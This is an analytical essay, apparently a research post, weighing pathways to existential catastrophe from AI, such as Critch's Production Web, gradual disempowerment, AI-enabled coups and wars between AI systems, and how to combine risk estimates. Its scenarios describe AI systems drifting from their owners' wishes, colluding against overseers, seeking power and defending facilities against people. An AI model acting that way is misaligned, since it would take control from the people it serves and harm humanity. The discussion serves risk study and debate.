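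In the best-known story, the Production Web, companies buy AI software that can manage staff and recommend business decisions. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so nearly all adopt it. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another, at a speed that banks and regulators can't follow. They sell people excellent goods at very low prices, which makes it hard to prove in court that they harm anyone. Even their board members can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or only appeasing it. By the time everyone agrees something is wrong, people depend on the companies for basic needs and the companies' facilities are too well defended to shut down. Eventually the companies use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

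Critch then retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves and keep up, and the ending stays the same. He compares this to friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others carry on and the stray catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. In the Production Web, competition to produce serves as the shared destination. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that reaches the same result whichever people or systems carry out each step. Changing the goals of one company or one AI system would therefore do little. Critch thinks the world probably needs both better goals in individual systems and less destructive competition between them.

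Paul Christiano, who researches alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), thought the systems in the story were misaligned from the start. He questioned the story passage by passage.

Critch says each company in effect maximises production, and its real objectives are an opaque product of training. Christiano asked why a company would have such an objective if its AI managers were serving its shareholders. A company that served its shareholders would also automate, trade with other automated companies and invest heavily, but it would hand over the proceeds when the shareholders wanted them. So competition explains why companies produce so much, but not why their owners stop receiving anything.

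Christiano also asked why an AI chief executive that served its board wouldn't explain to the board where things were heading. The outcome is bad for the owners, and an honest manager would want their help in avoiding it. The companies in the story still secure electricity and build factories while people run short of oxygen. He argued that if the individual systems were serving people, they would put the same effort into oxygen.

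Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. He described an AI chief executive that starts out serving its board well and meets regularly with the board, which can correct it. Because the meetings slow the company down, the board tells the system to act without them. The system may even warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. Every company's board does this and wishes that the others would stop. The systems are following instructions at each step. Critch used arithmetic to illustrate the danger of treating "nearly aligned" as "aligned". Multiplying 1 by itself a million times still gives 1, while doing the same with 0.9999 gives practically zero. The comparison assumes that small errors pile up and nobody corrects them, which fits the story because the boards have cancelled the meetings where they would have done so.

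Christiano said that a manager that keeps the board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants is a central example of what alignment research is trying to avoid, so he would not consider this a mild case.

The underlying disagreement is about cost. Christiano thinks that companies and countries could look after people at very little competitive disadvantage. If investors on average save 99% of their income and he saves only 95%, he estimates that his share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew ten-thousandfold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the saving rate, the fall is closer to a third, which helps his case. A disadvantage that small would take far too long to ruin anyone, unless keeping AI systems aligned is itself expensive.

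Critch suspected that the disadvantage would show up elsewhere. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A group that cares only about efficiency forms in one of them. That culture pulls ahead, so the other copies it. The two efficient groups then cooperate with each other better than their parent cultures do, because their aims are simpler. Christiano asked for an example, and questioned why American and Chinese widget makers would cooperate better than America and China. He argued that a firm that gave its best methods to foreign rivals would lose money, and competition would weed it out. Critch thought that two firms could well strike deals that benefited both, but the discussion ended without a concrete case.

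Christiano has the better argument about the story as Critch first wrote it. The companies have objectives that nobody chose, and they end up defending their facilities against the people they were meant to serve, which comes close to Carlsmith's definition of misaligned power-seeking. The version with the cancelled meetings is harder to classify, because the owners gave the instructions. Another participant pointed out that the story needs both a failure to align the systems and a failure of people to cooperate, and is no longer plausible if either is removed. On that reading, preventing misaligned power-seeking would prevent the Production Web, but so would an agreement among the boards. Critch could be right about why the boards let their systems drift even if Christiano is right that the drift is misalignment.

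The efficiency in the story is also open to question. One reviewer who admired the post noted that large firms can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may object. Another critic pointed out that governments regulate companies and even invade countries over threats much smaller than human extinction. If the AI systems advising American and Chinese leaders were honest, they would warn the leaders that an unregulated race could kill everyone, including them.

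### Wars between obedient systems

A different story in Critch's post does better on the test. Two countries each use AI to monitor the other's weapons, and each has promised all-out retaliation against any attack. One system malfunctions and falsely reports an attack. In one version the system retaliates by itself, in the other human officers follow their orders to retaliate because of its report, and in both the war kills everyone.

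A commenter offered a version of the story that is harder for Christiano's side to account for. In it, the AI systems serve their governments faithfully but are bad at bargaining. They recommend hair-trigger threats, the leaders agree, and once the fighting begins it moves too fast for anyone to stop. By Carlsmith's definition this is incompetence rather than misalignment, so preventing misaligned power-seeking would not stop it.

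The reply was that an AI system clever enough for leaders to trust with nuclear weapons should be able to forecast the war and warn them. That is a good reason to think the war unlikely. But leaders who have seen a system do well in other fields may wrongly assume it can also forecast wars, and a rivalry gives them less time to check. Even if the war is unlikely, it would still not count as misaligned power-seeking, because the systems fighting it would be obedient.

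*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts the failures of groups of AI systems into miscoordination, where systems with compatible goals get in each other's way; conflict, where systems with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where systems cooperate when people don't want them to. Whether a multi-agent failure is a separate risk depends on the kind of failure. Miscoordination and conflict can both happen between obedient systems. If AI systems collude against their overseers to gain power, however, that is misaligned power-seeking by several systems at once, which Carlsmith's fifth premise already includes because it concerns power-seeking in aggregate.

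Most failures of these kinds would fall far short of existential catastrophe. If two trading programs set off a market crash, that is a multi-agent failure, but people recover from market crashes. Anyone arguing that a pathway is a separate existential risk has to explain why people could not recover from it. In the war story, they could not recover because the systems have weapons that could kill everyone.

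Amodei doubts that well-behaved AI systems would keep a badly behaved one in check, the way rival countries check each other. Companies train their systems in similar ways, perhaps from a very small number of underlying models, so the same flaw could appear in many of them at once. According to Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness*, such a failure is hard to spot, because a person who sees every system reach the same wrong conclusion will take it for agreement. Shared flaws strengthen the narrow argument rather than adding a separate pathway. They make Carlsmith's fifth premise more likely by weakening one of the things that might contain an AI system that seeks power.

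### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot run without human work and thought. A state that relies on its citizens' taxes has reason to keep them productive, and an official can refuse to carry out an order he finds monstrous. People easily overlook how much this dependence protects them, because institutions have always needed them.

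If AI does people's work better and more cheaply, states and companies no longer depend on them. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that replace people grow richer and use their money to influence politics and public opinion in favour of replacing more. Competitors that keep employing people lose out. Eventually people can no longer command resources or influence decisions, and they might be left without the means to survive.

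This pathway needs AI that can replace people in most roles, and incentives to use it. It does not rely on the third or fourth premise, and it reaches the fifth, humanity's disempowerment, through competition. On the obedience question, Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. Critics disputed this in the online discussion of the paper, on grounds much like Christiano's.

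One critic argued that if people had AI systems that really served them, they could ask what would happen under a given arrangement. If the answer was that they would lose all their power, shareholders, board members and ministers would choose another arrangement out of self-interest, without needing to cooperate. On this view, handing decisions to AI wouldn't matter in itself. What matters is who gets to spend the profits, and some people still would unless the systems were misaligned.

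A co-author called this a good objection and agreed that an AI system aligned with one person might help that person escape a destructive race, but worried about how hard it would be to get everyone else to agree. Another reply follows from the paper's own argument. Companies and states, rather than individuals, develop and deploy most AI systems. If the systems serve those institutions, and the institutions serve people less well than they appear to, then obedient AI can disempower people. Even a prime minister or a chief executive is often more constrained by an institution than in charge of it. A defender of the paper added that when AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, a company that waits weeks for its directors to deliberate won't last.

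The second answer makes the obedience question harder. "Did what its owner intended" has a clear meaning when the owner is a person, but when the owner is a ministry, somebody has to decide whether its intentions are those of the minister, the law, or whatever the ministry rewards its staff for doing. Most of the disagreement between the critics and Kulveit and colleagues would remain even if everyone agreed on what each AI system would do.

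The two sides came closest to a factual disagreement over the cost of keeping people in charge. The critic expected a one-off cost, while the paper's defender expected a recurring one. If keeping people in charge costs a group a tenth of its resources once, the group keeps the other nine tenths for good. If it costs the group one percentage point of growth a year, its position relative to rivals halves about every 70 years. People can live with a one-off cost, but those who bear a recurring cost are eventually driven out or decide to stop paying it.

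Another objection is that power might pass to a few people, such as the shareholders of AI companies or the rulers of a state, rather than to AI systems whose values nobody shares. The critic who raised it accepted most of the process but asked for one concrete story in which every step is plausible and even the shareholders lose out. Nobody in the discussion offered one that satisfied the critic. A co-author conceded that the paper perhaps should have included human power grabs, and added that when change is slow, it is hard to tell people who are grabbing power from people who are trying not to fall behind.

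If this objection is right, gradual disempowerment would be a slow version of the human-directed pathway. It would still be separate from misaligned power-seeking, since obedient AI could bring it about. It is less clear whether it would be an existential catastrophe. Some participants thought not, because a few people would still control the future. But if everyone else permanently lost any say in it, that would arguably be a drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and Bales would call most of humanity disenfranchised.

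Another co-author, who warned that the rest of the team might not agree, said that much of what makes the subject interesting is its connection to takeover. In this view, gradual disempowerment makes an AI takeover more likely, much as a race between developers does, but in a more general way. The co-author admitted that the paper doesn't work out this connection in much detail. If AI systems already run the power stations, the banks and half the ministries, a misaligned system has less left to seize, and people have fewer ways to resist it. Someone could accept this argument and still agree with every objection above.

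### Accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts decisive risk, an abrupt catastrophe such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, with accumulative risk, in which AI causes many smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption, none of them existential on its own. Together these harms weaken the institutions that let a society recover from shocks, until the society collapses after a shock it would once have survived.

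In gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, society works well but no longer for people, while Kasirzadeh describes a society that becomes too fragile to withstand trouble. Her pathway may not need Carlsmith's first premise, since much less capable AI can cause many of the harms. It does not need the third or fourth, because obedient AI could do most of the damage. People who use AI to spread propaganda or watch their citizens usually get what they ask for, and preventing misaligned power-seeking would not stop those uses.

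The best objection is that the pathway explains collapse better than it explains why the collapse would be permanent. Societies have recovered from plagues, wars and the fall of governments, so Kasirzadeh has to show why a world weakened by many harms could not. If a war or pandemic causes the final collapse, AI is also only one cause among several, so a critic might reasonably call the result a risk from fragile institutions. Kasirzadeh's argument is stronger as an account of how other pathways become more likely. Carlsmith's fifth premise, for example, depends partly on whether people notice a trillion dollars of damage and contain it, which would be harder for governments that nobody trusts.

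### The answers

| Pathway | Premises it drops | Could obedient AI bring it about? | Would preventing misaligned power-seeking prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive misaligned AI (Amodei) | Power-seeking, from the later premises | No | Mostly, except where people have already given the system enough power |
| AI-enabled coups (Davidson and colleagues) | Third and fourth; people do the disempowering | Yes, if it obeys the plotters | No |
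| The Production Web (Critch) | Disputed; as first told, perhaps none | Disputed | Yes according to Christiano; so might cooperation among companies |
| Conflict between AI systems (Hammond and colleagues) | Third and fourth | Yes | No |
| Collusion to gain power over people (Hammond and colleagues) | None | No | Yes |
| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | Third and fourth | Disputed; it depends on whether "owner" means a person or an institution | Disputed |
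| Accumulative risk (Kasirzadeh) | Third and fourth, perhaps the first | Yes, for most of the harms | Not for most of the harms |

Three pathways are separate risks: AI-enabled coups, wars between obedient AI systems, and most of the harms in accumulative risk. A skeptic can argue that any of them is unlikely or that people would recover, but not that the narrow argument already covers it. Amodei's examples mostly fall under the narrow argument, except those in which AI systems already have enough power to cause destruction.

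Gradual disempowerment, accumulative risk and the shared flaws of similar AI systems all add to takeover risk, so an estimate for the narrow argument should include their effects however the rest of the dispute is resolved. Accumulative risk is also a separate pathway, but the case that it could lead to existential catastrophe on its own is weak until someone explains why the collapse would be permanent.

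People still disagree about whether the Production Web and gradual disempowerment are separate pathways. Anyone who lists gradual disempowerment separately is committed to claiming that AI can serve an institution faithfully while the institution stops serving people, that the disadvantage of keeping people in charge keeps growing without limit, or both. The first claim seems easier to defend because the budget advisers are already a small-scale example of it.

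## Estimating the total when pathways are added

Someone who has decided which pathways are separate may still want one figure for the chance that any of them ends in catastrophe. The calculation is short, but it depends on how far the pathways overlap, which the separate estimates don't include.

### How pathways combine

Suppose a person has estimated the chance of an AI takeover and then adds a worldwide coup carried out with obedient AI. The total is now the chance that at least one of the two happens. It covers every future that the first estimate covered, and perhaps some others, so it can't be lower. With A for the takeover and B for the coup:

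P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The last term removes the futures that the first two terms count twice. All of those futures belong to B, so the last term is never larger than P(B).

A broad argument includes every pathway in the narrow one, so its conclusion is always at least as probable, whatever the facts about AI. A writer who raises an estimate from 5% to 12% by adding pathways is answering a different question and may have learned nothing new about the danger.

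The total probability is at least that of the most probable pathway and at most the sum of the pathways' probabilities, capped at 100%. For example, with invented figures of 5% for a takeover, 5% for a worldwide coup, 4% for gradual disempowerment and 3% for a war between obedient AI systems, the total would be between 5% and 17%.

| How the four pathways overlap | Total | Working |
|---|---|---|
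| Nested: they all happen in the same 5% of futures | 5% | the largest figure |
| Independent: one happening tells you nothing about the others | about 16% | 1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.97) |
| Mutually exclusive: no two ever happen together | 17% | 5 + 5 + 4 + 3 |

The last two totals are close because unlikely events seldom happen together. The gap between them grows as the probabilities rise. Four independent pathways of 50% each give a total of about 94%, while adding them gives 200%, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 100%.

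Independence is a poor assumption here, since the pathways share causes. If governments and companies let powerful AI spread with hardly any checks, all four pathways become more likely. Suppose the catastrophes can happen only under those conditions, and that the conditions have a one in five chance of arising. To keep each pathway's overall chance the same, the four chances under those conditions must be 25%, 25%, 20% and 15%. If the pathways are independent of each other under those conditions, the total falls from 16% to about 12%. If the conditions have a one in ten chance of arising, the total is about 9%.

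Some pathways may also exclude each other. A regime that controls all the world's AI might prevent a war between AI systems, and extinction would rule out every later pathway. The question "how likely is a coup?" is therefore ambiguous. It could mean the chance that a coup is what actually ends humanity's prospects, or the chance that one would do so if nothing else did first. Estimates of the first kind can be added, because only one pathway can come first. But lowering one of them can raise the others, just as more people live long enough to die of cancer when fewer die of heart disease. In the independent version of the example, removing the takeover pathway lowers the total by about 4.4 points instead of 5.

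The probabilities of four pathways can't add up to more than four times the largest, so a mistake about how much they overlap can't change the total by more than a factor of four. Mistakes about the individual probabilities can be far larger. In a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the middle 90% of estimates for human extinction from AI by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%, even after the analysis excluded seven people who answered zero.

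### Dates, severity and conditions

Two estimates can be combined only if they refer to the same period. If somebody puts 10% on one pathway by 2100 and 5% on another by 2070, the sum of 15% doesn't give the total risk by either date. One repair is to assume that the first risk is the same every year from 2026, which turns 10% by 2100 into about 6% by 2070. Someone who expects the danger to peak when companies first build very capable systems should instead estimate the risk by 2070 directly.

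The estimates being added must also refer to the same severity of harm. In 2025 a panel of 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk in a Delphi study, in which experts rate anonymously over several rounds and revise their ratings after reading each other's reasons. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, they thought 18 of the 24 had a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. Adding those figures gives more than 180%, but a probability can't exceed 100%. Treating the risks as independent gives at least 85%, but the categories overlap heavily. For example, "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks" are separate items on the list.

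The panel's definition of catastrophe also included events much less severe than an existential catastrophe. It covered anything that caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. According to Carlsmith, Hurricane Katrina's losses exceeded the financial threshold. Someone could consistently assign a 10% chance to a catastrophe of that size and a tiny chance to human extinction.

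The sum of the 18 figures also doesn't represent anybody's opinion. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the experts rated likelihood only for risks within their own expertise. When all of them chose their top three concerns from the whole list, the order changed. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth, compared with twentieth by severity.

Some estimates are also conditional, while others aren't. If a person puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% given that somebody builds artificial general intelligence, and the chance that somebody builds it by 2070 at 60%, the figure to combine with other unconditional estimates is 6%.

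### What researchers answer

In 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and to divide 100% among the possible explanations. Three explanations involved powerful misaligned systems taking control of the future, two concerned war and deliberate misuse, and the last was "other scenarios". Of the 75 who replied, the median respondent gave the three misaligned-AI scenarios 50% between them. The "other" option had the highest median of any single answer, at 20%.

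Adding the medians for separate scenarios doesn't give the median for their total. Each named scenario in the survey had a median of between 10% and 12.5%, so the medians of the three misaligned-AI scenarios sum to less than 38%, but the median respondent gave the three a combined 50%. Means can be added, and the means in this survey sum to about 100%, as they should. Finding the median total requires calculating each respondent's total first and then taking the median of those totals.

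Individuals disagreed far more than the similar medians suggest. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave 70% or more, and 77% of respondents gave some scenario 5% or less. Respondents' median confidence in their answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The survey also defined a catastrophe "due to AI" very broadly, to include any that different decisions about AI would have avoided. One reader pointed out that this covers a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-behaved AI could have prevented if built in time. The surveyors had intended to include such cases but agreed that respondents may not have read the question that way. The survey supports the claim that researchers in 2020 saw several pathways as serious and thought the list was incomplete, but the exact shares deserve little weight.

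AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, asks about the total in a larger series of surveys of people who publish at the main AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports three versions of a question about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Each respondent saw only one version.

| What causes the catastrophe | 2022 survey: median, mean | 2023 survey: median, mean |
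|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5%, 15.7% | 5%, 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10%, 20.5% | 10%, 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | not asked | 5%, 14.4% |

Human inability to control AI is one way AI advances could cause the catastrophe, so the event in the second row cannot be more likely than the one in the first. Yet the median answer to the narrower question was twice as high in both years. Chance is unlikely to explain the 2023 result, because the gap between the two means is about 2.7 times its standard error, given the sample sizes of 1,321 and 661 and the spread of the answers.

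The medians make the gap look bigger than it is. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% varied only between 41% and 51% across the three wordings. Respondents were also doubtful about a central element of the narrow argument. Of eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have in 2043, "take actions to attain power" was the only one with a median rating below an even chance.

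AI Impacts published the next edition, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a summary of the results by the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the general question. The median has doubled since 2023 while the mean has risen by about two points, which again suggests a modest shift among people who answer in round numbers. Across all three wordings, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% at least 25%. Portfolio reports no separate median for the narrower question, and the pooled mean of 18.2% can't show whether the old inconsistency remains, because the pool also includes the hundred-year wording, which had the lowest mean in 2023.

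These are the most recent figures from a large sample of researchers, but only about 10% of the people AI Impacts invited replied. The survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to. Who responds can greatly affect the results. When the audience at a public event at Harvard answered a slightly reworded version of the general question, their mean answer was 50.5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

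In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the general question. The median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers in 2023. Kauk thinks the models' answers probably reflect published polls and other training data, so the agreement between models isn't independent confirmation. Surveys, experts or forecasters were mentioned in 18% of the models' explanations.

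### Why a longer list produces a higher estimate

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered an explanation for this kind of inconsistency in 1994, which they called support theory. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events instead of the events themselves. Each description calls to mind some amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence a person can think of for it. The judged probability of A as against B is the support for A divided by the support for both:

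P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The important assumption is that a general description usually has less support than its parts have in total when somebody names them. "A catastrophe caused by AI" brings a few images to mind, while "a takeover, a coup, a war or a gradual loss of influence" brings more, though the first description already covers all of them. Tversky and Koehler called this unpacking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the general description has a support of 10 and "no such catastrophe" has 90, which gives an estimate of 10%. If the four named scenarios have supports of 6, 4, 4 and 2, their total is 16, and the estimate rises to 16 out of 106, or about 15%, without any new evidence.

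One of their own experiments shows that unpacking can make an estimate more or less accurate. They asked people to estimate the chance that a randomly chosen American death had a given cause. One group put the chance of natural causes at 58% on average. Another group judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and those estimates summed to 73%, closer to the true share of about 92%. For unnatural causes, the general description produced an estimate of 32%, while the estimates for the named parts summed to 53%, even further from the true share of about 8%.

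Support theory would explain why the narrower question in the AI Impacts surveys drew higher answers. "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" names a mechanism, whereas "future AI advances" leaves respondents to think of their own. The theory allows one vivid part to receive more support than the whole. Some respondents may instead have read the narrower question as asking how likely people are to lose control, and others may have taken "AI advances" to exclude failures that they blamed on people. The surveys can't separate these explanations because nobody answered both versions.

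This tendency favours broad arguments. Readers will usually give a higher total probability to a list of seven pathways than to a list of three, even if the four extra pathways are versions of the others. To correct for this, someone who estimates the chance of a catastrophe by listing the ways it could happen should also list the ways people could avoid it and check whether the two estimates sum to 100%. Narrow arguments can lead to a different error, because people tend to underestimate the probability of whatever the list leaves out. In experiments on fault diagnosis in the 1970s, researchers removed whole branches from a list of reasons why a car might not start, and people moved far too little probability to "all other problems".

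### The objection to chains of premises

Carlsmith estimated the risk from his one pathway by multiplying the probabilities of a chain of premises. Nate Soares, a researcher who is much more pessimistic about AI, thinks this method lowers the estimate. Carlsmith's shorter version of the argument keeps the premises about building such systems and the difficulty of making them safe, and merges the last three into one. His estimate with it was again about 5%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares used the same version and gave the three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%.

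Soares thought that even 77% was probably too low. Some catastrophes would not satisfy all three premises, such as a company accidentally deploying a dangerous system that nobody wanted to use. He also suspected that he had committed the multi-stage fallacy, in which a person divides an event into many stages, gives each a moderate probability and multiplies them into a small number. One cause is that people feel overconfident when they write 98%. If a person never goes above 90%, six premises can't produce more than 53%, however strong the evidence. People also tend to forget that each probability should assume that all the earlier stages have happened, and a world where they have may be very different from the one they expect.

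Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, raised a related problem about the number of developers. The chain leads readers to consider whether a particular system would be dangerous, but avoiding catastrophe requires that no developer ever deploys a system that disempowers humanity. If 20 developers each have an independent 5% chance of deploying one, the chance that at least one does is about 64%. Someone who pictures a single careful company when assessing the premise will give a much lower estimate.

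Lifland recommended working backwards from the states of the world in which the danger would be over. Carlsmith replied that this would cover too much, including the misuse of obedient systems, merely mediocre futures and risks that have nothing to do with AI. He accepted that his report could have stressed that every actor must avoid deploying dangerous systems.

Lifland is unusual in giving both totals. His probabilities for the six premises multiply to 30%, and he predicted roughly 35–40% for any existential catastrophe from AI, whether or not it fits the premises, so in Lifland's view the pathways that Carlsmith left out add only 5 to 10 percentage points. The contest entry described in the first section put those pathways at about half of the total. Whether a broad argument is much more alarming than a narrow one therefore depends a good deal on how likely a person thinks takeover is.

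Soares prefers to treat the danger as disjunctive, meaning any one of several failures is enough to cause it. *ai doom is not only disjunctive*, a reply to him, points out that the form of an argument doesn't settle its probability. An argument that needs ten premises, each 99% likely, is still about 90% likely to hold, and a list of very unlikely alternatives gives a low total. Reluctance to write extreme numbers can distort a list of alternatives as much as a chain of premises. Someone who never goes below 5% for any pathway, and treats the pathways as independent, will get a total of at least 40% from ten of them.

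So the objection identifies a real bias, but that bias can't account for most of the gap between 5% and 77%. Soares himself said the gap implied substantial disagreement about the facts. He thinks, for example, that the main obstacle to inventing a weapon that could kill everyone is the quality of thought that goes into it, and that such abilities may arrive suddenly because a design that is 90% finished doesn't have 90% of the effect. Carlsmith answered that most technologies improve gradually, and that the first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet. Accepting Soares's view would justify assigning higher probabilities to Carlsmith's later premises, but it isn't enough that the argument is a chain.

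### Counting the ways to survive

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne turn the exercise round. They start from the assumption that powerful AI will destroy humanity and ask what could prevent it. Kate Vredenburgh, who replied to them in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, lists their four "survival stories":

- Technical plateau: scientific or technical limits stop AI from becoming powerful enough.
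- Cultural plateau: people ban the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: the powerful systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity.
- Perfect safety: people can reliably detect and stop dangerous systems.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail, so the chance of destruction is the product of each story's chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed. For illustration, if each story has a 50% chance of coming true when the earlier ones haven't, the chance of destruction is about 6%. If each has a 20% chance, it is about 41%. This is another chain, much like Carlsmith's. Its advantage is that it makes confident people specify what their confidence rests on. A reader who puts the chance of destruction at 1% has to explain how the four stories together give a 99% chance of survival.

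Support theory suggests that the method might also make readers too hopeful, because it names four ways to survive but gives only one general description of destruction. But readers begin by assuming the worst, which pushes their estimates in the opposite direction. Researchers could test which effect is stronger by giving the two versions to different groups in a survey.

Vredenburgh objects that the model fits only decisive risk, which she ties to an agent or group with centralised control. She says it leaves out accumulative risk, which Kasirzadeh describes as a gradual weakening of institutions. A technical plateau would not end accumulative risk, because people could keep putting existing AI into banks, armies and governments after progress stopped. Alignment would not prevent most of it either.

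The cultural plateau is also less likely to help. Cappelen and colleagues think that a serious accident is more likely than careful reflection to persuade people to ban powerful AI. But Vredenburgh argues that a system under accumulative strain may give no such warning. She compares this to the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks reduced their cash reserves. As long as banks that ran short could borrow from others, there was no failure to prompt stricter rules. She therefore recommends testing how well whole systems would cope with shocks, as central banks now do.

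In the illustrative version with 50% for each story, humanity has about a 94% chance of survival. If accumulative risk has a 3% chance of causing an existential catastrophe in those surviving worlds, it adds nearly 3 points, raising the total from about 6% to about 9%. Vredenburgh is right that the model omits this term. How large the term should be depends on whether the collapse would be permanent.

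Her reply also shows how people can miss the total risk when they look at one decision at a time. If a government approves 1,000 uses of AI and each adds an independent 0.01% chance of catastrophe, each approval looks harmless, but the combined chance is nearly 10%. Under a rule to avoid any choice with a serious chance of disaster, officials could grant each approval but should not grant all 1,000. Vredenburgh doubts that officials can tell from the rule itself whether to consider the approvals individually or as a set.

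### Are the numbers good enough to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in 2024 that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They consider three ways to estimate a probability. Insurers count past cases, but no past cases resemble human extinction by AI. Astronomers calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from a well-tested theory, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which is almost impossible to check for rare events. If one forecaster says 1% and another says 0.01%, both will usually see nothing happen, and it could take a very long record of similar forecasts to show which is more accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor say governments can't justify restrictions based on such numbers to the people affected.

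The surveys give this case some support. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents, though experts in AI, have no known skill at forecasting. They cite a related study in which college graduates gave answers that differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether the question included examples of other unlikely events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists selection and framing among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the 2023 survey and told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that he doubted most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis". Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and regretted it, complained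 that the survey asked about extinction without specifying a mechanism.

Van Erven's complaint is strongest against broad totals. A respondent who gives 10% for "future AI advances" doesn't have to say which pathway they mean, so a critic can't tell which part of the answer to dispute. Grace replied that it is worth knowing whether AI researchers take the danger seriously, and that at least one survey should ask. That is a good reason to record researchers' opinions, but a weaker reason to treat the 10% as a measurement of the risk.

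The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a government can't avoid judging the risk by refusing to state a figure. A ministry that does nothing about AI-enabled coups is acting as though the risk were small enough to ignore, and a stated figure at least gives others something to criticise. Many decisions also need only a rough answer. A government that would require companies to report dangerous incidents at any risk above 0.1% doesn't have to decide between 1% and 20%. The same uncertainty counts heavily against a measure that is justified only above 15%, because treating the same four invented figures as nested or independent could determine whether the total passes that threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

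Their objection therefore weakens a single total more than the figures for individual pathways. A total contains every error in its parts, plus a guess about overlap that few writers state. An estimate for one pathway, with a stated date, severity and conditions, may still be off by a factor of ten, but a critic can see what it means. People who publish a total could give the figure for each pathway beside it, say how far they think the pathways overlap, and report the range that follows. In the invented example this would be "between 5% and 17%, probably around 12%, because the same failures of government would make all four more likely".

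## Stating what evidence would count against each version

Critics need to know what would change an estimate as well as what it means. If someone puts the chance of an AI takeover by 2070 at 5% and can't name any observation that would lower it to 2%, there is little point in gathering evidence to persuade them. The main reason to keep the case for existential risk narrow is that a narrow claim is easier to test, but this holds only if its defenders say what they expect to see before any catastrophe. Critics accuse the best-known defenders of not doing so.

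### Why a wider claim is harder to test

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *Logik der Forschung* (1934) that scientists learn by trying to refute their theories. No number of white swans can prove that every swan is white, but one black swan refutes the claim. Popper considered a theory more informative the more observations it rules out. "It will rain on Tuesday morning" rules out more than "it will rain some time this week", so more observations could refute it.

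A prediction of catastrophe resembles the claim that a black swan exists somewhere, which no number of white swans can refute. Adding a date makes the prediction refutable, but only once the date has passed. Until then, people can only look for evidence against it, meaning observations that are less likely if the prediction is true than if it is false, and lower their confidence accordingly.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a person gives misaligned power-seeking a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the other pathways 10% between them, and no catastrophe 80%, and treats the three as mutually exclusive. Capable AI agents then work for several years, with real opportunities to misbehave, and nobody catches one seeking power. The person had thought this clean record 20% likely if misaligned power-seeking was going to cause a catastrophe, because some systems would probably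 have been caught, and 80% likely otherwise. Each new probability is the old one multiplied by the probability of the clean record in that case, divided by the sum of the three products.

| What the future holds | Belief before | Chance of a clean record | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from misaligned power-seeking | 10% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 2.7% |
| Catastrophe from another pathway | 10% | 0.8 | 0.08 | 10.8% |
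| No catastrophe | 80% | 0.8 | 0.64 | 86.5% |

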